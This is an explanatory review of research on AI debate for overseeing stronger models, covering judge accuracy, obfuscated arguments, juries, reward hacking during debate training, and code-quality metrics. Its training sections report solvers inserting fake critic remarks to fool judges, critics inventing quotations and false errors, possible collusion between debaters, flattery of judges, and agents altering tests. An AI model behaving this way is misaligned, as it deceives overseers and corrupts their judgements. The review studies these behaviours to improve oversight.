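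F1 = 2 × (wrong answers the judge rejects) / (all answers the judge rejects + all wrong answers)

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for right and wrong answers. Suppose 74 of 100 programs work. A judge that accepts all 100 has 74% accuracy, but its F1 is 0.85 for working programs and 0 for faulty ones, so its macro-F1 is 0.43. If it instead catches 13 of the 26 faulty programs and wrongly rejects four working ones, its accuracy rises to 83% and its macro-F1 to 0.75.

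The table shows how many points of macro-F1 (out of 100) debate added over consultancy. The last two columns show how often the judge worked through the answer itself in the correct verdicts the researchers reviewed.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate | Judge checks, consultancy | Judge checks, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
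| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Three pairings gained 14 to 16 points from debate. The other two showed no measurable gain, though the experiment could have missed an improvement of three to five points. Where debate helped, judges accepted fewer wrong answers, with false positive rates falling by 7 to 10 points, and did not reject many more right ones.

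Elasky and colleagues explain the split with two conditions. The critic must be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge must check what the critic says. In all five pairings, the critic was better at checking answers than at producing them. Two pairings still gained nothing, because the critic could classify answers only about as well as the judge could unaided.

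*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) describes a success and a failure. In the first, the proposer's program had to build a tree, a set of points branching out from a single root. A point's size counts the point itself and everything below it, and the sizes of all n points had to add up to a given total s. The program declared this impossible only when s was less than n. But the smallest possible total is 2n − 1, which occurs when every other point hangs directly from the root.

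Without a critic, the judge retraced the problem's sample cases and accepted the program. When a critic pointed out the true minimum and gave a case where the program would fail, the judge could check this without being an expert programmer. It worked out the minimum itself, tried n = 3 and s = 3, found that the total would have to be at least 5, and rejected the program.

In the failure, the critic correctly objected that a program gave the wrong output when n was 0. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, wrote a table of checks that wrongly showed the program treating n = 0 as a special case. It dismissed the critic's point with high confidence, though rereading the code would have confirmed the objection.

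The explanation is plausible, but it rests on only five pairings. Both conditions held in three and both failed in two, so the experiment can't show whether either condition is enough on its own. The task may also matter, since both puzzle pairings gained but only one of the three code pairings did. The explanation does fit the February result, in which weak judges treated confident arguments as evidence.

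### One criticism was enough

Rebuttals rarely changed the verdict. In the three pairings that gained from debate, the judge gave the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time when it saw only the proposer's answer and the critic's opening statement. Kenton and colleagues also found no significant difference between one round and three. The original debate proposal relied on successive rounds to narrow a dispute, but in these tasks a good critic could name a small, checkable fault immediately.

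The gain did not come merely from giving the judge more to read. On the code problems, using two independent consultants instead of one made no clear difference to Qwen3.5-35B and made Qwen3-4B worse.

The gain from debate depends heavily on how good the judge is without a critic. The original prompt told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence. With a simpler prompt, Qwen3.5-35B's macro-F1 after consultancy rose from 0.69 to 0.77, while its score after debate hardly changed, so the gain fell from 14 points to 7. With the original prompt and the larger Qwen3.5-122B as the judge, the gain was only 3 points.

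In the successful pairings, the judge came within three points of the critic's own score. A lab that trusted the critic could therefore do about as well by letting it decide. Debate is more useful when the lab trusts only the weaker model, but its value then depends on how well the judge copes with a critic that tries to mislead it. The experiment doesn't test this, because the critics chose their own side and had no training in winning debates.

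### People gained more consistently than models

For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) collected 507 human judgements across five set-ups. They wrote true and false statements about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. In one debate, Claude Opus 4.5 argued that US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft, and a second copy argued that the policy concerned only exploratory research. The debaters had assigned sides and three turns of at most 100 words.

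About half the participants started with a false belief about the general topic, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Reading a debate raised accuracy on the specific statements from 41.3% to 57.6%. Accuracy fell slightly after consultancy, from 51.3% to 48.8%.

The improvement with debate is statistically significant, but 57.6% is not far above guessing. The debate group also started ten points lower than the consultancy group, so it had more room to improve. The groups finished nine points apart, but the percentages imply only about 90 people in the debate group and 80 in the consultancy group, so a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. The study is better evidence that debate can correct some mistaken people than that it beats consultancy by a wide margin.

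People's confidence helped somewhat in telling which verdicts to trust. People who had read debates, either alone or before a group discussion, gave the right verdict 61% of the time. When they stated a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, they were right 75% of the time, but only 28% of their verdicts were that confident.

Results for model judges varied widely. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, which could be chance. The small Gemma 3 4B fell from 72% to 48%. The larger models' training data probably included many of the facts, so the debaters gave them little new information.

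The researchers also instructed models to start from either a true or a false belief about the topic. With these instructions, GPT-4o gained seven points from debate and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained ten, while the other three large models barely changed. The title's claim that weaker models do not correct their judgements is therefore too broad. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, which would also explain the earlier results with hidden text.

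### Contested questions with a true answer

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) used 121 controversial claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against scientific papers. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block airborne particles less well than surgical masks. Half of the 68 human judges held mainstream views about the disease, and the other half were sceptical of those views.

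After debates between two copies of GPT-4o, judges were right 70.1% of the time, up from 63.2% before. After consultancy, they were right 60.0% of the time, down from 61.4%. The difference came mainly from judges with mainstream views, who gave up a correct answer in 23% of consultancy sessions but 9% of debates. For sceptical judges, debate's advantage was smaller and could be due to chance.

The study assigned each consultant a side, so about half of them argued for something false. Judges were right about 84% of the time when the consultant argued for the truth and 37% of the time when it didn't. By a rough estimate, a consultant that chose its own side would need to choose correctly only about 70% of the time to match debate, if people responded to it in the same way. Debate therefore helps judges more when it replaces an unreliable adviser than when it replaces a good one.

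Model judges also did better with debate than with consultancy on these claims. GPT-4o reached 69.8%, about the same as people. It reached 78.5% when it was told to imitate the human participants' backgrounds and beliefs and the debaters knew about those backgrounds. Debate can therefore help models judge disputed facts, at least when the debaters provide sources.

### Contested questions without a true answer

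Many research decisions are not like this. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky and colleagues suggest that a critic could find a hidden assumption in a proposal or a second explanation for an experiment's result, but they haven't tested this. It seems a reasonable hope when the judge can confirm the fault. A critic could show that the filter team had tested its filter on the same pages it used for tuning, but no similar fact would settle whether the project was worth four months' work. In TASTE, discussion could clear up misreadings but not disagreements over how much novelty should count.

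*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) used 145 moral dilemmas and other subjective questions. These have no true answer to score against, so the study can measure persuasion but not the judge's accuracy. The researchers asked each of four models for its view several times, in different wordings, and kept only the questions that every model answered consistently. The models then debated before Claude 3.5 Haiku.

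All four models won more often when they argued for the view they had originally given. This may be because lying is harder, or because the models share many of the judge's leanings, so that a debater arguing for its own view is often arguing for the judge's too. The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, picked the same side of a question whoever defended it in about 85% of its verdicts on average. When GPT-5 compared the arguments themselves, it rated those that went against a model's original view as clearer and more relevant.

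Letting models choose their side may also encourage flattery. When the researchers described the judge as someone who would disagree with the model's original view, the model often chose to defend the judge's view. A proposer that has information about its judge's preferences could likewise choose an answer to please the judge.

Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025), in *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, tested whether models recognise that reasonable people disagree on questions such as whether live music is more enjoyable than recorded music or whether parallel universes exist. The researchers had no true answers to score against, so they counted how often five models remained neutral. Most models often called a question debatable when answering it directly, but they took sides much more readily when comparing two written answers or judging a debate, even though they could declare a tie.

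The share of ties depended mostly on which model was the judge and very little on which models debated. Radharapu and colleagues conclude that judges stick to their initial position. That fits the other study of subjective questions, but the share of ties alone doesn't show which side a judge took. Neutrality also isn't always right, because a lab that can fund only one of two projects has to choose even when there are good arguments for both.

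Model judges can also be tested on how closely they agree with people. In *Debatable Intelligence*, Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues (2025) had 23 models rate 631 speeches on controversial topics. Fifteen people had already rated each speech. The stronger models ranked the speeches much as people did but gave lower marks. They also rated speeches by GPT-4.1 above those of expert human debaters. This comparison tests whether a model can recognise a good speech, which may still defend a false claim.

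### Arguments too tangled to check

The programming problems suit debate because a single failing input is enough to show that a program is wrong. But some false arguments have no weak point that anyone can find.

Suppose a dishonest debater presents a 1,000-step argument for a false conclusion. At least one step must be wrong, but neither debater knows which. If the honest debater objects only that there is an error somewhere, the judge can't tell whether the objection is right, because a dishonest debater could say the same about a valid argument. If the honest debater has to name the faulty step, a random guess may have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right. A false argument of this kind is therefore much easier to make than to refute. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described this problem of obfuscated arguments in 2020, after running debates between people.

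Elasky and colleagues note that the formal analysis of this problem doesn't directly apply to their set-up, because it assumes a different structure of debate and specific limits on computation. That is a fair point about the mathematics, but a critic that can find a bug in a short program might still miss the flaw in a long argument that a future AI will be safe.

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras offer a partial solution in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One model, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims, and another, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. The prover then has to say where an estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues from there.

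The estimator no longer has to locate the error. In the example above, it could give each of the 1,000 steps a probability of 99.9%. If the steps are independent, the chance that all are true is only about 37%, so the judge has good reason to doubt the conclusion. A prover that can't tell which step is wrong can't easily show that any particular estimate is too low.

The same numbers show why the method needs an extra assumption. If the right probability for each step were 99.99% instead of 99.9%, the chance that all the steps are true would be about 90%. An honest prover with a sound argument could then lose because of differences too small for anybody to settle. The proof therefore assumes that the honest debater has a stable argument, one whose conclusion doesn't change when the estimates shift slightly. The honest debater can then win with about as much computation as its opponent uses.

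A conclusion that several separate experiments support might meet this requirement, because it could survive a mistake in one of them, but a long chain of reasoning in which every step is essential probably would not. It is unclear how many important claims in AI safety have stable arguments. The method also still needs a judge who can correctly settle the small claims at the end.

### Judges with predictable errors, and juries

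A judge's consistent mistakes, which repeated votes don't correct, are especially dangerous in debate because a debater can exploit them. Suppose a judge is right about 99% of small claims but believes almost anything that comes with a precise percentage. A dishonest debater could steer every dispute towards such a claim and win far more than 1% of the time.

Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata call this judge hacking in a 2026 paper on recursive debate. According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris, Witte and Akata argue that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and that a jury of varied judges might reduce the risk. A debater would then have to find a claim that fools most of the jury.

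Carro and colleagues tried several ways of combining judges. For human judges, the best was a vote weighted by confidence. The groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it, slightly better than with an ordinary majority vote. This result came from reanalysing verdicts that people had already given. Letting people discuss the debate before their final answer did not improve their accuracy, which was 63% before the discussion and 62% after it.

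Discussion could reduce accuracy when every juror was the same model. The researchers formed panels of three or seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 and gave some copies a true starting belief and others a false one. In panels of three, copies with the true belief that were in the minority after the debate gave up the correct answer 26% of the time, while minority copies with the false belief switched to the correct answer only 18% of the time. In panels of seven, the figures were 17% and 9%. When the researchers required panels of three to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49% to 44%.

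Mixed panels did better. In panels of seven drawn from five different models, only 11% of the correct minority jurors changed their answers, compared with 28% of the mistaken ones, and accuracy rose from 58% to 64% during the discussion. These jurors also had different fictional backgrounds, so the benefit may not have come from the mix of models. Enlarging a panel from three judges to seven made no reliable difference.

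These results suggest that varying the jurors helps more than adding jurors, which makes sense because copies of one model often make the same mistakes. But the debaters argued for fixed statements and could not steer the dispute towards claims that the jurors tended to get wrong. We don't yet know whether a jury would withstand a debater that had learned to do this.

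## What happens when models are trained on debate verdicts

Few of the debaters described so far had been trained on their judge's verdicts, although Irving, Christiano and Amodei intended debate as a way to train models. Training tests a judge much harder than a single verdict does, because each step moves the model towards whatever the judge accepts.

Suppose one in 1,000 of a model's solutions includes a claim that an expert has checked it, and the judge tends to accept that claim. A batch of ten solutions would contain the claim only about 1% of the time, so best-of-10 would rarely exploit the weakness. But if each training step raised the odds of the claim by 5%, it would appear in half of all solutions after about 140 steps. Testing the judge on the original model's solutions would have shown little sign of this problem.

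*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of drift on open-ended questions in medicine and science. GPT-4o-mini marked a small model's answers against rubrics, and its marks were the reward. Every 25 training steps, the researchers asked three leading models whether the answers really met the criteria that GPT-4o-mini had newly credited. In medicine, the share that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65%, although GPT-4o-mini had agreed with the majority of the three on 83% of the medical criteria before training.

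A stronger judge was much more reliable. GPT-OSS-120B, which had agreed with the majority on 92% of the medical criteria, wrongly credited 15% to 21% of the new ones, with no upward trend. But a lab training its best model may have no stronger judge to use.

### A solver, a critic and a weaker judge

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, Google DeepMind, August 2026) tested whether a critic could make up for a weak judge. The team trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed frozen throughout and solved about 67% of the held-out problems on its own. The model in training started slightly below that but soon passed the judge.

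The researchers compared three ways of training. In the plain RLAIF version, a solver wrote a solution and the judge decided whether the final answer was right. In the debate version, a critic attacked the solution before the judge decided. In the third version, a program checked the final answer against the known one, which gave an approximate upper limit on what training could achieve. The first two versions didn't use the known answers to set rewards, so the researchers could use them to see when the judge accepted wrong answers.

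The judge voted eight times on each solution. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour and the critic's was the remainder, so six votes for the solver gave it 0.75 and the critic 0.25. One model played both solver and critic, with different prompts. In each role it could reason privately at length, but the judge saw only the visible text.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton, members of the team, explain in the post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that a developer would keep only the solver's first answer after training. They compare the critic to a lawyer who argues as forcefully as possible whatever the facts. On this view, a dishonest critic is acceptable as long as its attacks make the solver more accurate.

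In earlier debate training, by contrast, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) assigned each debater an answer. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* describes how they trained an 8-billion-parameter model to win debates about reading-comprehension questions. After training, the model won 82.5% of debates against its earlier self, and the judge became about four points more accurate. But the experiment couldn't show whether winning debates teaches a model to find better answers, because the debaters didn't choose which answers to defend.

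### Measuring reward hacking

Kenton and colleagues tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC, which compares its verdicts with the truth:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of right answers the judge accepts, TN the number of wrong answers it rejects, FP the number of wrong answers it accepts and FN the number of right answers it rejects. The MCC is 1 for a perfect judge, 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth and −1 for one that is always wrong.

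Suppose the solver gets 70 of 100 problems right throughout, and each of the judge's eight votes on a solution agrees with the others:

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Solver's average reward | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 65 of 70 | 10 of 30 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Solver learns to persuade | 69 of 70 | 25 of 30 | 0.94 | 0.29 |
| Critic learns to persuade | 20 of 70 | 2 of 30 | 0.22 | 0.24 |

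In the second row, the solver's reward has risen sharply even though it is no better at mathematics. The MCC also falls in the third row, where a critic has persuaded the judge to reject sound work. Kenton and colleagues therefore treat a falling MCC as the sign of reward hacking by either player.

A falling MCC doesn't by itself prove that a model is exploiting the judge. As a solver improves, its remaining mistakes may become subtler and harder to catch, as Iyengar found with wrong programs, and this could also lower the MCC. The evidence of exploitation is stronger when the solver's reward rises while its accuracy falls.

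### Debate kept the judge useful for longer

Under the plain judge, the solver's accuracy rose, peaked and then declined, while its reward kept rising and the judge's MCC fell steadily. The solver had learned to insert comments in the voice of the judge or of an imaginary critic. Such comments appeared in about 90% of solutions 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all of them by 60%. The judge's visible assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

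In one problem, a boss puts letters numbered 1 to 9 on a secretary's pile in order, and the secretary always types the top one. The secretary has typed letter 8 before lunch. In how many orders might the secretary type the remaining letters after lunch? The solver assumed that letter 9 would arrive next and be typed first, and answered 128. It added remarks from an imaginary critic who could find no flaws, and the judge accepted the solution. The right answer is 704, because the secretary might have typed letter 9 before lunch or might receive it after typing some of the others.

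With a critic, the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy levelled off near its peak instead of collapsing. In one debate, the solver had to find the smallest value of an expression in three positive numbers. It found a lower bound for a certain quantity, then assumed the quantity could reach it. The critic pointed out in fewer than 100 words that, at this bound, a cubic equation that had to have three positive solutions had only one real solution. The judge checked this and rejected the answer.

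The highest accuracy on held-out problems was 74.7% with debate, 72.6% with the plain judge and 77.3% with verified answers. Debate therefore recovered this share of the gap between the other two:

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) = 2.1 / 4.7 ≈ 45%

The figure sounds larger than the two-point improvement behind it, and it is quite uncertain. If the plain judge's peak had been one point higher, it would have been 30%. The results come from three runs with the plain judge, four with debate and only one with verified answers. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.87% probability that debate had the higher peak, but acknowledge that the estimate is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

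The lasting accuracy matters more because, without known answers, a lab can't tell when accuracy has peaked and could easily train too long and end up with a worse model. Debate made the stopping point less important.

Debate also trained the solver more slowly, because the researchers cut the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment, to a quarter of its usual value and used only about half of each batch to train the solver's solutions. This may explain some of the delay in reward hacking. But when they matched solvers and critics from different points in training, neither player showed consistent improvement after about the first 40% of training. Accuracy remained stable after that, which suggests that debate did more than slow training down.

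Labs may be able to decide when to stop training without paying for an outside judge. Mahmoud and colleagues had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then calculated how much less likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the model absorbs what the rubric rewards. In all four of their main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the three-model panel's scores peaked. A lab can use the gap to decide when to stop, but it doesn't improve the reward.

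### A weaker judge and a rebuttal

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. In the plain version, the solver quickly hacked this judge. Adding a critic helped, and letting the solver reply to the critic helped further, so that the solver's accuracy nearly matched what it had reached with the standard judge and a critic.

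The rebuttal gave no advantage with the standard judge, which fits the results of debate without training, where one criticism was usually enough. It did help with the weakened judge, possibly because that judge was easier to bluff. The critic trained with the weakened judge learned to invent quotations from the solution and to claim falsely that the solver had misread the question, and a rebuttal let the solver correct these claims. The extra round improved the verdicts but didn't make the debate more honest, because the solver also learned to use bold text, capitals and accusations in its replies.

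In another test, the researchers told the solver to give a convincing wrong answer. Training soon overrode the instruction, and the solver's accuracy peaked at about the same level as without it, presumably because solving the problem was an easier way to win. When they also told the critic to mislead the weakened judge, the critic kept inventing errors throughout training, but the solver still improved. This is mildly encouraging, though a model might not abandon a hidden aim acquired during earlier training as easily as an instruction in a prompt.

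The training also overrode instructions to be honest. One version of the critic's prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. But its reward was higher whenever the solver lost, and by the end it rarely conceded.

### Why the critic needed a word limit

In early experiments that didn't limit how much the critic could write, it wrote more and more and won on almost every problem. According to Brown-Cohen and Kenton, the solver's accuracy then collapsed. The solver learns from differences in reward between its attempts at the same problem. If the judge rejects every attempt, right and wrong solutions earn the same reward, and the solver has nothing to learn from.

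The researchers therefore told the critic to stay within 50, 100 or 150 words in different runs, and reduced its reward in proportion to any excess. All three limits kept training stable. At 150 words the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated, but the solver's accuracy held up. Kenton and colleagues think that, with current models, a critic will probably learn to exploit the judge unless something restrains it.

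A 150-word limit leaves enough room to name one unjustified step in a solution to a competition problem, but it may not leave enough to explain why an experiment's result has another plausible cause, or how two assumptions in a long argument contradict each other. The limit makes bluffing harder, but it also rules out some honest criticism, which would probably do the most harm on tasks with subtle faults.

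Other changes worked less well. When the judge compared two solutions instead of assessing one, the solver learned to exploit the judge even faster. Making the solver set out its work in short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy. The researchers also trained a critic using the known answers. It learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict.

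### Why similar experiments gave different results

Wells and colleagues, also in 2026, trained debaters on mathematics with a weaker judge. Their solver became more accurate too, but their critic learned to mislead the judge, which increasingly rejected correct solutions. The critic emphatically called sound work incomplete or inadequate. In longer debates, it learned to endorse a solution at first and condemn it in its final speech.

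Kenton and colleagues point to the difficulty of the task. Wells and colleagues used an easier set of problems, MATH, which their model could already mostly solve and judge before training. They also limited its reasoning to 768 tokens, probably to leave it room to improve. The model that Kenton and colleagues trained still had a lot to learn in both roles, so getting better at mathematics may have been an easier way for it to earn reward.

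The word limit seems at least as important. The critic in the experiment by Wells and colleagues could write several hundred words, and it behaved much like the DeepMind critic did before it had a word limit. The two studies agree more than their headline results suggest, because in both an unrestrained critic learned to exploit the judge.

The two studies differ more in what happened to the solver's accuracy, which kept rising in one and collapsed in the other. The last row of the table suggests how a misled judge can still be useful. The judge accepts only 29% of right answers, but it accepts even fewer wrong ones (7%), so a right answer still earns about four times as much reward on average. The solver can learn from that difference even while losing most debates. The DeepMind critic may have won so consistently that too little of the difference remained for the solver to learn from.

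In *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026), Gould and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment used best-of-N as a low-compute stand-in for training. For each of 28 questions in coding, visual puzzles and formal mathematical proof, they generated 50 solutions, 50 criticisms of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each criticism. They could then simulate a stronger critic by giving more weight to the criticisms that most damaged a solution, and a stronger solver by favouring the solutions that survived criticism. The main experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the debater and a weaker Qwen model as the judge.

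When the solver faced the judge alone on the coding questions, stronger selection won more approval from the judge but lowered accuracy. Adding a critic reduced this problem on code and formal proofs. Adding a rebuttal helped further on code and puzzles but made results worse on proofs, where giving the solver more time to think worked better than debate.

Strengthening the critic made almost no difference, though Arcadia Alignment notes that its estimates became too noisy to rule out a small benefit. In the DeepMind study, early experiments with a frozen critic did no better than the plain judge, and the researchers concluded that the critic had to learn alongside the solver. These results need not conflict, because best-of-N chooses separately on each question and never changes the model, while a solver in training can discover what a frozen critic tends to miss and exploit it on every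 problem.

In one of the group's examples, a judge reached the correct verdict because of a critic's faulty arithmetic. A program used a formula for the average number of random steps needed to visit every point of a network. The critic tested the formula on a centre joined to two outer points, where it gives 6, and claimed that the right answer was 4. The judge's confidence in the program fell to zero. The formula is wrong, but the right answer is 5. A critic trained against this judge could learn that a confidently stated number is enough to persuade it.

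There is less evidence on more elaborate forms of debate. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained models in prover-estimator debate and report misaligned incentives, even though they had matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions.

### What open-ended research would require

These accuracy measurements all come from tasks with known answers. In research, a critic might say that a proposal for the web-page filter is unoriginal or that its result won't hold for larger models. The judge can't quickly check either claim, so a critic could learn to make such objections whether or not they are true. The solver might respond by choosing projects that are easy to defend, even when others are more worth doing.

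A lab would also need a way to notice if training had gone wrong. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest training small models with a small judge, then substituting for the truth the verdicts of a more powerful judge that took no part in the training. That seems reasonable where the stronger judge is reliable, but it may not be reliable at choosing between research proposals, given the models' weak results on TASTE.

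The stronger judge's verdict can also depend on what it looks for. After Mahmoud and colleagues used their better judge to train a model, strong models that followed the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, while strong models that judged without a rubric preferred the answers from before training. The trained model's answers covered more of the rubric's points but were less accurate, less concise and less relevant. A critic that argued only about the rubric's criteria would probably not have prevented this. The critic would need to raise faults outside the rubric, and the judge would need to be free to count them.

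Tricks that a model learns on open-ended tasks could also spread to other tasks. Kenton and colleagues found that the gap between rewards on training problems and on new ones was much larger when rewards came from verified answers than when they came from a judge. They suggest that the judge's weaknesses are similar from one question to the next, while mathematical skills are more specific. If so, a few exploitable tasks could teach a model habits that it uses everywhere. Brown-Cohen and Kenton similarly worry that a coding agent that earns rewards by altering its tests might learn more generally to ignore what its user wants.

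Debate also requires both players to keep trying to win. Two copies of a model that shared a hidden aim could agree to fool the judge, so Brown-Cohen and Kenton propose starting debate training before a model has any such tendency. The DeepMind experiments can't show whether that would work, because their solver and critic had no evident reason to cooperate.

A useful next step would be to try research tasks with delayed or hidden answers. A lab could train debaters to predict which of two published methods had worked better, as Wen and colleagues' models did without debate, and withhold some experimental results to test whether the solver had improved. It could also plant flaws in otherwise sound proposals, such as testing the filter on the pages used to tune it, and track how many of the flawed proposals the judge accepted as training went on. Both tests would need new material regularly,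 since models might already have read the published results or learned to recognise the planted flaws.

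## Whether more computation produces worse code

Code should be easier to judge than a research proposal, because a test suite can reject a faulty program automatically. But a program can pass its tests and still be hard to maintain. If agents write more such code when developers give them more computation, the extra computation may just be producing slop. It would be a different and more serious problem if computation itself made the code worse. Most of the well-known studies show only that tests miss poor quality.

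### What the tests check

Suppose the team with the web-page filter asks an agent to make it handle German pages as well as English ones, and the agent reasons for an hour before writing any code. Tests on sample pages would show whether the filter keeps the right ones, but not whether the extra reasoning produced a simple design or an elaborate one.

The team could instead generate 50 versions and keep one that passes. If ten pass, the tests give no reason to prefer a clear version over one that copies the whole English filter and changes a few words. As with any accept-or-reject judge, extra attempts make a pass more likely but don't make the tests a better measure of quality.

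An agent can also revise one version repeatedly, running the tests after each edit. It may add a special case for each failing page until every page passes, and no test will make it remove special cases it no longer needs. In a team of agents, one might write the filter while others handle storage and reports. Tests can confirm that the parts work together, but they won't show that three agents have each written their own function for detecting the language. If agents write the tests as well, they can build the same misunderstanding into both the code and its tests.

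Stroebl and colleagues found that false positives become more common with more attempts, because the later attempts go mostly to harder tasks. Average quality can therefore fall even if no individual program gets worse. Suppose an agent with one attempt per task passes the tests on 60 easy tasks, and 54 of its programs are good enough to use. With 20 attempts per task, it also passes on 20 harder tasks, but only six of those programs are good enough. The share of usable programs falls from 90% to 75%. The team gains six usable programs but has to find 20 bad ones instead of six.

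The tests may also be wrong. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit by engineers and AI agents of SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of tasks from real software projects, and estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Some tests rejected correct programs because they required details that the instructions never mentioned. Others checked so little that incomplete programs passed. An agent that keeps working until such tests pass may be using its computation to meet an arbitrary requirement.

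### Would maintainers accept the code?

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has twice compared test results with human review. The smaller study, *Research Update* of August 2025, gave 18 tasks from two large open-source projects to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The model's code passed the original developers' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff reviewed 15 of the submissions, including four that had passed, and found none that a project could accept unchanged. All four passing submissions lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. The reviewers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a passing submission, about a third of the time the original developers spent on the whole task.

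For the larger study, published in March 2026, METR recruited four maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three widely used Python projects. They reviewed 296 patches, or proposed code changes, by five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The patches were for tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, and 265 of them had passed its tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 patches that human developers had written and the projects had accepted. METR didn't tell them which patches came from people.

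The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, so their decisions depended partly on chance or personal preference. To allow for this, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. If maintainers would accept a model's patches on 34% of the issues, its adjusted rate is 34/68, or 50%.

After this adjustment, the models' acceptance rates were on average 24 percentage points below their test scores, compared with 35 points before it. These figures imply that an average model passed the tests on about 57% of the issues, and that maintainers would have accepted its patches on about 22%, or 32% after the adjustment.

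The adjustment assumes that maintainers would reject good AI patches as often as they rejected human ones. This is reasonable if standards have changed or maintainers differ in taste. But METR notes that the maintainers may have recognised some of the human patches. If that made them more lenient, the true baseline is below 68% and the adjusted gap is smaller than 24 points.

Minor quibbles don't seem to explain the gap, because the results were similar when METR counted any patch that the maintainers considered at least 80% of the way to being acceptable. About 85% of the human patches met that standard. Some rejected AI patches were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Others passed the tests but broke other parts of the program or failed to fix the issue. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality, where GPT-5 was noticeably weaker than the Anthropic models.

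METR doesn't conclude that agents can't write acceptable code. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. Better prompts might also have fixed many of the problems. The maintainers worked without the automatic checks they normally use. On the other hand, METR told them to ignore missing tests, which favoured the models. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is now more than a year old.

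METR also found that acceptance rates had risen 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores. This would be worrying if it continued, but the evidence is weak. When METR included only models that had been the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1.

### When agents extend their own code

A bad design has little time to cause problems in a single patch, so *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy et al., 2026) had agents build 36 programs in stages, with 196 checkpoints in total. At each checkpoint, an agent received new requirements and had to extend its own code without seeing the tests. One program began as a tool for searching Python files and later had to search other languages and repair the code it found. An agent that had written Python-specific rules throughout the program would have to rework them.

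GPT 5.5 did best of the 15 models, passing every test at 14.8% of checkpoints. No model completed a whole problem. Passing every test is a strict standard because tests from earlier checkpoints still apply, so one early mistake can make every later checkpoint fail. GPT 5.5 passed the core tests, which cover only features stated in the requirements, at 66.8% of checkpoints.

Orlanski and colleagues measured two kinds of slop. Erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in very complicated functions:

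mass of a function = CC × √(lines of code)

erosion = mass of functions with CC above 10 / mass of all functions

CC is cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a function, which is usually one more than the number of yes-or-no decisions in it. Verbosity is the share of lines that are wasteful or duplicated:

verbosity = lines that are wasteful, duplicated or both / all lines

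Suppose the web-page filter has three functions:

| Function | CC | Lines | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the pages | 3 | 16 | 12 |
| Decide which to keep | 12 | 36 | 72 |
| Write a report | 4 | 9 | 12 |

Only the middle function has a CC above 10, so erosion is 72/96, or 0.75. If 12 of the 61 lines match a wasteful pattern, nine are duplicates, and three are both, verbosity is 18/61, or about 0.30. Before the agent added German, the middle function might have had a CC of 8, in which case erosion would have been zero. One function crossing the threshold can therefore change a small program's score greatly, so averages over many programs are more informative.

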